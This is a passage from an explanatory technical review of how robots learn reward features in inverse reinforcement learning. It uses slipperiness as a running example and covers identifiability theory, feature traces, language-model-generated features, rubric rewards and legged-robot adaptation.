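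Rewards are ambiguous even before we consider features. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why behaviour doesn't reveal a person's reward function. If someone is indifferent to everything, all behaviours are equally good, so indifference can explain whatever they do. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. And two quite different reward functions may make the same behaviour best in the one environment where the robot is watching.

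Much of this is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a robot that only has to act well doesn't need the exact reward, just one that makes the same behaviour best. For example, measuring slip from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 makes no difference to the robot's decisions if the weight is divided by 100. But replacing slip with shine changes what the robot does when it reaches a dusty floor.

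Watching people in several settings also helps. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), each task adds a known reward to the person's hidden one. If two hidden rewards make the same behaviour optimal in every such task, they can differ only by a constant, which has no practical effect. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes how combining tasks or kinds of feedback can remove ambiguity.

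Even a complete list of rewards isn't a list of features. Suppose the robot learns that its owner gives a score of −6 to stepping on wet tile, on ice and on a sleeping dog. The obvious category to form is "things to avoid", which includes all three. But that category doesn't isolate slipperiness, since wet tile makes a couch easier to move and a sleeping dog doesn't. To find slipperiness, the robot has to learn how floors affect movement as well as how people feel about them. A trip may yield only one reward, while the camera and the feet produce thousands of numbers that the robot can try to predict. Prediction is therefore the more promising source of concepts, if the robot can overcome the scrambling problem.

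### How time and interventions can help

The proof that scrambled factors are undetectable treats observations as unrelated to one another. Robots have more information than that, because they know when each observation happened and can change things to see what follows.

Most of the theory comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for recovering separate sources from mixtures, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones in a room. Nonlinear ICA allows the mixing to be a complicated distortion as well as a simple sum, which is closer to how a floor's properties combine in a photograph. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) reports that Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this problem has infinitely many solutions with no simple relation to one another. Later researchers made it solvable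 by adding an auxiliary variable, which is something else the learner can observe, such as the time.

Suppose the robot knows the season. In summer, slipperiness and brightness each have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, and the scrambled features u and v are uncorrelated, as before. In winter, some floors are icy and others have grit on them, so the variance of slipperiness rises to 4, while that of brightness stays at 1. The round cloud is now stretched in one direction. The correlation between u and v becomes −0.6, so the robot can reject them. Only s and b are independent in both seasons.

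Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, turned this idea into a general theorem and a training method. A network learns to distinguish real pairs of an observation and its auxiliary variable from pairs in which the variable is random. In the example, it would have to spot which floors carry the wrong season. Under the right conditions, the features it learns in doing so are the original sources. In plain words, the main conditions are:

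- Different combinations of hidden factors always produce different observations.
- The factors are independent of one another once you know the auxiliary variable.
- The auxiliary variable changes how the factors vary, strongly enough and in sufficiently different ways.

The last condition rules out a winter that quadruples both variances, because the cloud would grow but stay round, and the robot would learn nothing about the cloud's axes.

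*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that even when all the conditions hold, the order of the factors, their signs and any stretching of their scales that preserves the ranking of values remain unknown. The robot might recover grip instead of slipperiness, or the square of the friction coefficient instead of the coefficient. It could still rank floors correctly, but a weight based on an even scale would need adjusting.

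The requirement that different factors produce different observations is hard to meet for slipperiness. Two floors with different friction can look identical in a photograph, so no theory can make photographs alone sufficient for learning the concept.

The recent past can also serve as the auxiliary variable. A floor is usually about as slippery as it was one step ago, while the glare on it changes whenever the camera moves. A learner that looks for slowly changing causes therefore has some chance of separating slipperiness from glare. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that a learner can do without an auxiliary variable if the links between hidden factors and measurements are suitably sparse.

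Causal representation learning, a closely related field, allows the hidden variables to affect one another, as when rain makes a pavement both dark and slippery. Its methods often rely on interventions. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys this work, including a 2022 result in which Brehmer and colleagues recovered hidden causes from pairs of observations made before and after random interventions. The learner doesn't have to know what each intervention changed. A robot could collect such pairs by stepping on a tile, pouring soapy water over it and stepping on it again.

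But soapy water also makes the tile shinier. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) notes that a common strategy relies on the distinctive trace of an intervention on a single variable, and that it fails when an intervention changes several at once. Changing the robot's shoes would isolate friction better, since it alters the friction without changing how the floor looks. With single-variable interventions, the number of environments needed grows at least in proportion to the number of hidden variables, while interventions on several variables could in principle require fewer. Much of the theory also assumes unlimited data, and proofs that a method works with a realistic amount have come more slowly.

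### Useful features that networks find anyway

Neural networks often find useful features in practice, and some people take this as evidence that the difficulty is overstated. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and human concepts, discusses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. When researchers train a network on a task such as telling valid sentences from invalid ones, the difference between the numbers for "man" and "woman" becomes roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". The researchers don't specify a gender feature, but having one helps the network reject "the king sat on her throne". In another experiment, researchers used pictures of eight kinds of object to teach a network to place pictures among the words. The network then placed pictures of unfamiliar kinds, such as cats, in roughly the right area.

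None of this contradicts the theorems, because these networks have strong biases and their training data are highly structured. Networks with convolutional layers, for example, are biased towards patterns that can appear anywhere in an image. Children are biased too, and tend to assume that a new word names a whole object, which helps them learn "truck" but not "slippery". Still, the success of neural networks shows that a fairly general bias can be enough to find many useful features, which is good evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the counting argument.

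Learning to predict sentences is weaker evidence that a machine would find human concepts unaided. As Sotala acknowledges, people wrote the sentences, so a network that learns to predict them is largely recovering categories that people already had.

### Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

If every good learner formed much the same concepts, ambiguity would matter less, because the robot's bias would tend to lead it to our concepts. *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI* (2015), also by Sotala, reviews evidence that the human brain forms concepts with a fairly limited set of mechanisms, which engineers might be able to copy. His later post suggests that copying them may be unnecessary, because there may be a best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, and quite different learners could all arrive at it.

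In the discussion below the post, Sotala adds that this also requires that the same organisation be best for both brains and computers, and that the brain has evolved to come close to it. He thinks the second condition probably holds for some tasks, such as combining sight and touch, but not for recent ones such as abstract mathematics. Friction may be a doubtful case, because Karimpur's participants confused it with weight.

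The AI researcher John Wentworth has built a research programme around convergence. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides his idea into three claims: a short summary of a physical system captures what matters far away from it, these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and many kinds of mind will converge on them. Slipperiness looks like a good candidate for such a concept, because the contact between a shoe and a tile involves an enormous number of molecules, but someone planning a step needs little more than the coefficient of friction.

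Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when such a concept must carry over from one learner to another. Their two learners, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about the same observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose the observations are how far a robot's feet slide on one floor during a morning walk and an afternoon walk. Alice's hidden variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

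- Mediation: once you know the variable, the morning's slides tell you nothing further about the afternoon's.
- Redundancy: you can work out the variable from the morning's slides alone, or from the afternoon's alone.

Friction roughly meets both conditions if the walks are long and the floor doesn't change. By the theorem, if Bob's hidden variables also satisfy mediation, they completely determine Alice's natural latent. Bob may track many other things, but friction must be recoverable from his variables, because anything you can work out from either walk alone is information the walks share, and his variables have to account for everything they share. Only a natural latent has this guarantee, because Bob could use just the morning's slides as his hidden variable, and Alice's variable would then have to be recoverable from those. If the conditions hold only approximately, the conclusion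 does too.

The theorem guarantees only that Bob's variables determine friction, not that he has a friction variable. The scrambled u and v determine slipperiness too. The result also depends heavily on the choice of observations. If the robot records camera images as well as slides, the two walks share the floor's colour and pattern along with its friction. A natural latent would then have to include every lasting property of the floor, and the theorem would not single out slipperiness. For some sets of observations, no natural latent exists.

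Wentworth and Lorell also argue that because babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before hearing it. This is a good argument that people share concepts, or at least the means of forming them, but people also share a body plan and an evolutionary history, so machines may not form the same concepts. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, whom Sotala quotes, raised this worry in 2012. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes a similar point with two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first forms the concept "blue", the obvious explanation is the difference in cameras. Similarly, a drone could observe floors for years without having any use for the concept of slipperiness.

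Researchers have also looked for convergence inside real networks. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) holds that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared model of reality. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they used a vision network's internal activity to find the ten most similar images, and a language model's to find the ten captions most similar to that image's caption. The score is the share of the ten that match. They found that the score rose as language models improved.

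Koepke's team reported a score of 0.135 for one pair of networks, or a little over one match in ten, compared with 0.01 by chance. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. They argue that two networks may have the same nearest neighbours in a small collection because it contains nothing closer. Given a photograph of a wet tiled floor and only a thousand alternatives, both might match it to other floors. With millions of alternatives, the vision network might match it to dry tiles of the same colour and the language model to icy paths. Agreement held up when the neighbourhood grew in step with the collection, so the networks do seem to share broad categories. The team found no evidence that they share finer ones, and the benefit of stronger language models levelled off for recent models.

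Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large networks can also look similar by chance, partly because they have more layers and researchers report the best match between any two layers. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled pairs. After the correction, the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which things are close together but not on how far apart things are.

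The dispute has continued through 2026. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that networks share relationships across the whole collection as well as among neighbours. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that about 88% of the shared links in that analysis join nearest neighbours, so it mostly repeats the earlier evidence. They also show that a correction like Gröger's can itself remove a trend, so overall convergence remains an open question. They attribute at least part of the fall that Koepke's team saw to the test becoming stricter, because the ten nearest items are much closer together in a huge collection.

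*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says nobody agrees on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the networks may share spurious correlations. For example, most of the New York undergraduates said they would look for shine, so photographs and captions made by people like them could lead a vision network and a language model to the same mistake. These studies also use general collections of images and captions, so two networks could both group floors together without either representing friction.

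### In what sense discovery is harder

Discovering a feature often takes more data than weighting one, but the arguments don't show that it must. The amount depends on how well the learner's bias suits the problem, as the robot that needed only six examples illustrates. Weighting also looks easier than it is, because whoever supplied the slip score had already searched for the feature.

The extra ambiguity is harder to dismiss. A robot can usually resolve uncertainty about its weights by watching the same person in more varied conditions, but uncertainty about its features may require a different kind of evidence, such as a change of season or shoes. To use that evidence, the robot also has to assume that the change affected the hidden causes in a helpful way, which it can't fully check without already knowing what they are.

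The strongest remaining reason is that nothing guarantees a discovered feature will match the human one. The positive theorems concern the factors that produce the robot's own observations, and people's categories may not correspond to those factors. A robot that discovered friction perfectly would still have disagreed with most of the New York participants about which glossy boards were safer. Designers know what they meant a supplied feature to measure, but somebody has to find out what a discovered feature measures and then decide whether a mismatch is the robot's mistake or ours.

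## How can a missing reward feature be built or taught?

A robot that has no measure of slipperiness can acquire one by combining simpler measurements, learning from raw sensor data, being taught by a person, or using a feature that a language model generates. These methods differ in how much of the concept people have to supply.

### Combining simpler measurements

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) describes an algorithm that starts with a large collection of components, which are simple measurements written by designers. Many of them may be irrelevant to the task. The algorithm builds features by joining components with "and" to form conjunctions, such as "the car is going fast and a police car is nearby".

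The algorithm alternates between two steps. First it looks for a set of rewards, one for each state, that would make the person's behaviour the best choice, while staying as close as possible to what its current features can express. Then it fits a regression tree to those rewards. The tree applies a series of tests to the components and sorts the states into groups with similar rewards. The test results that lead to a group form a conjunction, and these conjunctions are the features for the next round.

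Suppose a robot's components include "shiny" and "wooden", and it watches someone avoid waxed hardwood and dusty linoleum. At first it has no features, so it must give every floor the same reward. To explain the detours, it needs lower rewards for shiny wood and dull linoleum. A tree that splits floors by whether they are wooden and then by whether they are shiny produces four groups, and the robot can penalise the two that the person avoids. A weighted sum of the two components could not do that. But the robot now has two separate features, each with its own penalty, and nothing in its model marks them as cases of the same thing.

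Levine and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated highway with two styles of driver. The "lawful" driver goes fast but does not speed in the right-hand lane, and the "outlaw" speeds except near police cars. The lawful driver averaged a speed of 2.41, on a scale where 1 is slow. The new algorithm averaged 2.31, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which can only weight the features it is given, averaged 1.05.

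Another method that builds features, MMPBoost, matched the driver's average of 2.41 exactly when the researchers gave it a useful speed feature to start with. However, it still sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, so it had not learned the driver's rule. Levine and colleagues suggest that this is because MMPBoost compares only two paths, the driver's and its own current best, while the first step of their own method considers every state.

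In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2013) also build conjunctions from components that designers define in advance. They report that their method predicted real taxi drivers' behaviour from GPS records with high accuracy.

The components limit this approach. A robot with five yes-or-no sensors could combine conjunctions to express any of the 4.3 billion categories those sensors allow. But if a waxed floor and a varnished one both register as shiny, wooden, dry, warm and light, no combination of conjunctions can distinguish them. Levine and colleagues note that the learned reward carries over only to environments where the components are defined. Designers could add components such as "waxed", "oily" and "dusty", but they would choose these because they already know what makes people slip.

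### Learning from the raw state

In 2016, Wulfmeier et al. and Finn et al. published methods that need no list of features. In this approach, called deep IRL, a neural network takes in the raw state and outputs a reward. The robot plans the best paths it can find under the network's current rewards and compares them with the person's paths. It then adjusts the network to raise the reward along the person's paths and lower it along the robot's, and repeats the process. The network's inner layers can compute whatever helps, so the network learns the features and their weights together.

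Of the methods here, deep IRL comes closest to discovering a feature. People still supply the demonstrations, the sensors and the network design, but nobody tells the robot which categories matter.

Its weakness is that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. One reason is that a demonstration gives evidence only about a path's total reward. In the soup example, the person acts as though the wet route loses 6 more points than its length explains. Suppose a yellow warning sign stands in that corridor on wet days. One network might subtract 0.6 points for each of the ten metres of wet tile, while another might subtract 6 for the sign and nothing for the tile. Both give route A −16 on wet days and −10 on dry days, so they predict the person's choices equally well, however many trips the robot watches.

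The two networks give different scores when water spills in a new place. For a new 12-metre route with five metres of wet tile and no sign, the first network gives a score of −15, so the robot crosses the carpet instead, which scores −14. The second network gives the wet route −12, so the robot drives through the water.

Another reason is that good demonstrations leave out most situations. A careful person never carries soup across ice, so the robot gets no readings from ice, and the network can assign ice almost any reward low enough that avoiding it is still worthwhile. Bobu and colleagues give a similar example with a robot arm. After one demonstration of someone keeping a cup away from a laptop, the robot could also infer that the person wanted the cup upright or liked curved paths.

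A flexible network can represent all these explanations. Bobu and colleagues used one for comparison that had two layers of 128 units and took 27 numbers as input. It has about 20,000 adjustable values, while a linear reward with three given features has three.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a standard way to choose among rewards that fit a person's behavior, which is to take the least committal one that matches the person's feature averages. This helps set the weights on the features but doesn't determine which features to average, so the robot can't use it to decide between wet tile and warning signs.

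More varied demonstrations would help, such as ones from days when someone forgets to put the sign out. But the robot can't determine in advance which variations it needs, and people have to provide every demonstration.

### Teaching the feature separately

A person who knows which feature the robot is missing can teach that feature directly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for doing this, which the 2022 paper extends. The teaching starts when the robot's confidence drops and the robot asks for help.

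The person gives the robot a few "feature traces". In each one, they guide the robot from a state where the feature is strong to a state where it is weak, without letting it rise along the way. To teach closeness to a laptop, they hold the robot's hand above the laptop and move it away until it is far enough. They only have to get the order of the states right and don't have to give numbers, which people are bad at.

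This monotonicity assumption is what makes a trace so informative, because any earlier state should have a higher value than any later one. A trace with n states therefore gives

n(n − 1)/2 comparisons

A trace of 20 states gives 190 comparisons. The traces in the robot experiments had about 31 states on average, which gives 465 comparisons each. The person produces all of these with one movement of the arm, although they are not independent, since the 30 comparisons between neighbouring states imply the others.

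A neural network learns to give each state a feature value that agrees with the comparisons. It uses the Boltzmann formula with feature values in place of rewards. If an earlier state's value is two points higher than a later one's, the earlier state ranks above the later one with probability 0.88, the same as for route B on a wet day. Training adjusts the network to make the observed orders as probable as possible. Occasional mistakes by the teacher do little harm, because the formula allows for some comparisons being the wrong way round.

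Knowing only that values fall along each trace doesn't put different traces on the same scale, since one might run from 10 down to 8 and another from 3 down to 1. The method therefore also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low value. When the network compares two starts or two ends, it is trained to give each a 50% probability of having the higher value. A teacher who can't begin at the maximum can give a lower starting value, such as 50% of the maximum.

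The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it couldn't explain. With the new feature, it can interpret the push and adjust the weight.

### A trace for slipperiness

To teach slipperiness this way, you might press the robot's foot onto an oily tile and drag it across a damp patch, a dry tile and finally a rubber mat. The robot would record its camera image and the forces on its foot throughout. Twenty recordings would give it 190 comparisons, each with the more slippery surface first.

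Shine probably falls along this trace too, so the robot could learn shine instead. A second trace could start on dusty linoleum and end on clean linoleum, where the floor gets shinier as the grip improves. Together, the two traces would rule out shine. Other traces would need to vary the colour, the lighting and the position of the slippery patch. If the oil is always by the fridge, the robot might only learn to avoid the fridge.

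Traces have an advantage over demonstrations here because they start on the surfaces that a careful person avoids. But the teacher also has to rank the surfaces correctly. Someone judging by eye might rank glossy black paint ahead of glossy white, as most of the New York participants did. The method tolerates random errors, but it would learn a mistake that the teacher makes every time. Tilting samples of each floor until a weight slides would give a more reliable order, but the person would then be measuring friction for the robot.

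What the robot learns also depends on its sensors. If it sensed only the positions of its joints and of the objects around it, it could learn where the slippery patches were but could not recognise a new one.

### How well feature traces work

Bobu and colleagues tried the method on a real arm with seven joints. The state consisted of 27 numbers, the three-dimensional positions of the joints and of objects in the scene. For features that depend on how the cup was tilted, they used nine numbers describing the hand's orientation. An experienced teacher taught six features:

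- height above the table
- how far the cup was from upright
- closeness to a laptop
- closeness to a laptop that had moved since training
- closeness to a person, with more space needed in front than at the sides
- being above or between two objects

The researchers compared each learned feature with the true one in 10,000 states spread over everything the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for good results on the table and fixed-laptop features. The feature involving two objects needed more traces, and even then the network learned its general shape but missed the detail.

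The network performed worse when it received positions and orientations together. Moving an arm usually changes both, so these 36 numbers overlap a great deal, and the network picked up accidental patterns between them. Performance suffered most for the moved laptop and for closeness to a person. Results improved when the researchers chose which set of numbers the network saw. They also tested an automatic rule that trains one network on each set using half the traces, then keeps the one that does better on the other half. The rule chose correctly about 85% of the time. When the researchers cut the state to the nine numbers that mattered for the two-object feature, the network also learned the missing detail.

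So people supplied the traces and also decided what the robot should pay attention to. Its state had only 36 numbers, far fewer than a camera image has. A robot learning slipperiness from video would face many more accidental patterns, and the researchers leave learning from images to future work.

Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three of the features in a simulator, because the pandemic ruled out using the real arm. Each gave ten traces per feature by dragging the simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to an untrained network's. The gap between novices and experts was not statistically significant, but with 12 people that doesn't show the two groups were equally good.

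All participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach and showed them a picture of it, so the study doesn't test whether people can work out for themselves what a robot is missing. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people would know how to give traces for something as abstract as comfort.

### Feature traces against deep IRL

The researchers next compared the rewards each method produced. In the first set of tests, the robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant, but lacked a third that mattered. The deep IRL network received the two known features as well as the raw state. It also got more data, since its demonstrations averaged 61 states while the traces averaged 31.

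With expert teaching, feature traces gave a more accurate reward than deep IRL at every amount of data. Accuracy kept improving with more traces, while deep IRL showed no such trend with more demonstrations. Novices' traces also gave a more accurate reward than deep IRL, even though the novices used a mouse and deep IRL learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

The second set of tests was harder because the robot started with no features. The person taught it one, two or three features and then gave one demonstration per feature to set the weights. Deep IRL received 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations instead. When only height above the table mattered, deep IRL and feature traces produced equally good behaviour. When an expert taught two or three features, feature traces did better.

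Separately taught features had no reliable advantage over deep IRL when the robot combined several features from novices. Errors in the separate features seem to have added up. Bobu and colleagues note that the comparison favoured deep IRL, which again had expert demonstrations on the real arm. They expect novices to do better by moving a real arm than by dragging a simulated one, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The result also shows a risk of teaching features separately. A robot that relies on a badly taught feature can't correct it by adjusting its weight, whereas a network that works from the raw state doesn't have to use that feature.

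The taught robot usually did better, which is not surprising because a person had told it what mattered, while deep IRL had to infer that from behaviour. The experiments show how much this information helps, which is a good reason to ask for it when a person is available. They provide less evidence about how well deep IRL would do with far more data.

### Asking a language model for the feature

People have written a great deal about what matters in kitchens, so a language model may be able to stand in for the teacher. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, developed a method called ALGAE that combines this idea with ordinary IRL. It works in a loop:

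1. The robot plans the best path under its current features and weights.
2. A language model receives this path, the person's path and a description of the task and surroundings. It names the feature most likely to explain the difference.
3. The language model writes a short program that computes the feature from the raw state.
4. IRL fits weights to the longer list of features.
5. If the robot's new path is close enough to the person's, the loop stops. Otherwise it starts again.

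In the soup example, the length-only robot would plan to take route A, but the language model's input would show that the person took the carpet. If the input also mentioned a wet floor, the model would very likely suggest counting the metres of wet floor. IRL could then fit the weight for that count from a few trips.

The researchers tested ALGAE with GPT-4o on small grid worlds, a simulated robot arm, and a real mobile robot with tasks such as watering a plant. In the grid worlds, the robot had to avoid a stove or lava, or find water. Some grids also contained irrelevant objects, such as a ball, to test whether they would mislead it. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best, ALGAE scored 1.00 for both the stove and lava and 0.99 for water when the goal moved after training. With the arm, it scored 0.90 for keeping a cup away from a laptop.

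Peng and colleagues say that ALGAE finds and defines missing features without human input. But in the simulated tests, the program determined when to stop by comparing the two paths on the true features, which a deployed robot wouldn't have. They suggest that a user could judge the robot's behaviour instead, which would require human input.

The hidden features were also ones that people describe easily. "Keep away from lava" is familiar advice, and the program needs only the positions of the robot and the lava. Slipperiness is familiar too, but whether a program can compute it depends on what the state contains. If the state labels wet floors, the program can count them. If it includes the forces on the robot's foot, the language model could write down µ = F/N from physics textbooks. If it contains only pixels, a short program is unlikely to be enough.

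ALGAE might also add several features where a person would use one concept. It could add "wet" after a detour around a puddle and "dusty" after a detour around spilled flour, each with its own weight. The language model might propose "slippery" immediately, but ALGAE doesn't require the more general feature if a narrower one explains the difference. The language model could also suggest "shiny", which would pass the check if the shiny floors in the demonstrations happened to be the wet ones.

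A language model can also help a robot ignore irrelevant details. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with spoken or written instructions. The language model infers from the instruction which parts of the state matter, and training makes the reward insensitive to the rest. If an instruction is ambiguous, the model uses the demonstrations to clarify it. A robot told to keep the soup away from wet floors could learn to ignore the colour of the walls, much as Merker and colleagues' robot ignored irrelevant features.

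### Learned criteria for judging text

Developers of language models have much the same problem. People can say which of two answers they prefer, but a preference doesn't reveal the reason for it. Developers usually train a neural network to score the preferred answer higher. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) points out that this hides the reasons in the network's weights, and proposes expressing them as a list of criteria in ordinary language. Its method extracts detailed criteria from individual preferences, then compresses them into a short core list.

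A list like this is called a rubric, and it often works like the linear reward in IRL. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), a model that can read both images and text scores an answer on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. It repeats the scoring three times and takes the middle score to reduce errors. The reward is the weighted sum of these scores, which is w·φ with the model's judgements in place of measured features.

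Suppose people compare two answers about carrying soup across an icy yard, and a rubric scores each answer on three criteria: "warns about slipping" (weight 3), "gives a practical precaution" (weight 2) and "is brief" (weight 1). An answer that scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on these criteria gets 4 points, and one that scores 0, 0.5 and 1 gets 2. If people prefer the first answer, the rubric's ranking matches theirs.

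Several groups now train models to write such rubrics. *OpenRubrics* (2025) trains one model to write criteria for a given request and another to use those criteria to choose between answers. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for supportive conversations. Its rubric writer produces criteria and weights, and gets more reward when its rubric more clearly favours the response people preferred. The writer therefore learns something about people's priorities from their choices, as in IRL.

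*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) adds a verifier, which tests whether the criteria a model wrote to explain a preference lead back to the same choice. The system revises or discards criteria that fail. The paper rightly calls this a weak safeguard, because if the answer that mentioned slipping was also longer, "gives more detail" would pass as easily as "warns about slipping". As with the cleaner's trolley, the remedy is to compare cases in which detail and warnings about slipping vary separately.

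Instead of adding up points, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners estimate a student's ability from answers to questions that differ in how much they reveal about it. The paper treats an answer's quality as a latent variable and infers it from which criteria the answer meets, so the criteria determine what the variable means. This works when all the criteria concern the same quality and an answer is more likely to meet each one as that quality rises, an assumption much like the one behind feature traces. The method can also pick the most informative criterion to check next, which reduces calls to the judge.

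Rubrics already work well as training signals. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training with checklists clearly outperformed training with a judge's overall numerical ratings. It left learning the criteria's weights to future work, so its emphasis is almost the reverse of classic IRL, where the machine learns the weights.

In most of these systems, a language model proposes the criterion and decides whether an answer meets it. A robot that uses ALGAE at least has to compute its feature from sensor readings, and the result can prove wrong when the robot moves. A language model checking whether an answer "warns about slipping" only has to recognise a warning in text, not predict whether anybody would slip.

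### The price of needing little data

Ten traces or a few demonstrations can be enough because people have already supplied most of the concept. With traces, a person has already picked out the feature and can recognise when it rises and falls. ALGAE needs only a few demonstrations because it relies on an enormous amount of human writing. Component features also reduce the data needed, provided that designers have thought of the right ones. Deep IRL gets the least help of this kind, and in Bobu and colleagues' tests it performed poorly once the reward combined several features.

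Teaching a feature is often worth the effort for a household robot. People who teach a feature know what they want it to mean, so it is more likely to match their concept than one the robot found alone. A feature that is listed separately is also easy to reuse. The same measure of slipperiness could have a negative weight for carrying soup and a positive one for sliding a couch. A deep IRL network trained only on carrying soup may never learn to separate slippery from undesirable.

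There is still only indirect evidence that these methods could produce a feature for slipperiness. The robots mostly learned distances, heights and angles, which an engineer could have written in a line or two of code. None of them had to learn how a surface responds to a foot. The robots learned from people's movements, preferences and words, and a person who always walks around ice provides very little information about what happens on it.

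## Do machines that slip, or watch things slide, come to represent slipperiness?

A robot that walks onto a slippery floor learns how the floor affects its feet, which it can't learn by watching someone walk around it. Researchers have looked for information about friction inside walking robots, networks that predict how a block moves when a robot arm pushes it, and models trained only on video. All three can carry some, but it is less clear how much of that information people built in, and whether it amounts to a feature for slipperiness or something vaguer.

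### How a robot learns to walk on oil

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method that lets a legged robot adjust to new ground within a fraction of a second. The four-legged robot used, the A1, walks blind, sensing only its joints, the tilt of its body and which feet are touching the ground. Training takes place entirely in a simulator, in two stages.

In the first stage, the simulator varies the friction and height of the ground, the robot's load and the strength of its motors, which are described by 17 numbers. One network, the encoder, compresses these into eight numbers called the extrinsics. Another network, the policy, uses the extrinsics and the robot's sensor readings to control the legs. The two networks learn together by trial and error, with a reward for walking forwards and penalties for things like wasted effort and jerky movement. Nobody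 specifies what each of the eight numbers should represent.

The real robot can't look up the friction of a floor, so in the second stage the researchers train an adaptation module to estimate the extrinsics from the last half second of movement. The simulator supplies the right answers during training. The estimate is possible because the legs never move exactly as the policy commands, and the difference depends on the conditions.

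For example, a 12 kg robot presses on the floor with about 118 newtons. If the friction coefficient is 0.8, its feet can push sideways with up to 94 newtons before they slide. On oil with a coefficient of 0.2, the limit is 24 newtons. A step that needs 40 newtons of sideways force works at the higher coefficient, but on the oil the feet slide, and the same command leaves the joints in a different position.

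The researchers let the simulated robot walk using the module's poor early estimates, so that the module learns from stumbles as well as from smooth walking. On the finished robot, the module updates its estimate of the extrinsics ten times a second, while the policy adjusts the legs a hundred times a second. In simulated tests where the conditions kept changing, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 52.1% without the adaptation module and 76.2% when given the true extrinsics.

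For the slippery test, the researchers poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the real robot's feet in plastic. The robot crossed in 90% of runs. In one run that they plotted in detail, it started to slip after about two seconds, and the first and fifth extrinsics changed. The robot then got back to roughly its normal rhythm, with slightly more force at the knee, but those two extrinsics stayed at their new values.

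This persistence matters because a detector of sudden disturbances would have returned to normal once the robot was walking steadily again. These two numbers behaved more like an estimate of a lasting property of the surface. In another run, the researchers dropped a 5 kg load on the robot's back and plotted the second and seventh extrinsics, which also changed. That suggests different conditions affect different numbers, but each plot shows only two of the eight, so the load may have changed the first and fifth as well. We also can't tell from one oily sheet whether the same numbers would respond in the same way to ice, dust and gravel.

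### What the designers supplied

Friction was one of the 17 numbers that the simulator gave the encoder, with training values from 0.05 to 4.5, so the designers had already decided that it was worth tracking. They also discouraged slipping by penalising the robot whenever a foot moved while touching the ground. The robot learned to estimate how slippery the floor was at that moment, which is useful, but it didn't discover for itself that slipperiness exists.

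The encoder did learn one thing on its own, which was how to combine the 17 numbers into eight. Kumar and colleagues argue that the extrinsics don't have to be correct in any absolute sense, as long as they produce the right movement. If two conditions require the same steps, the encoder can merge them. For example, a 12 kg robot on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.34 and a 17 kg robot on one with 0.24 can both push sideways with 40 newtons before slipping. The encoder might represent these situations in partly the same way, although the second floor is clearly more slippery.

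Merging the 17 original numbers helps with walking. A version trained to estimate those numbers instead succeeded in only 56.5% of the simulated trials. But a quantity that means "take short, careful steps" is less reusable than one that means "slippery", since knowing how to step would be little help in deciding where to slide a couch.

A later experiment shows that a robot can depend heavily on its extrinsics. In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the method to Cassie, a two-legged robot that falls over more easily. In simulation, Cassie stayed up for an average of 14.0 seconds when it kept updating its estimate of the extrinsics, and 7.1 seconds when the researchers froze the estimate after the first moment. Friction was only one of the conditions that varied, so we don't know how much of the difference it accounts for.

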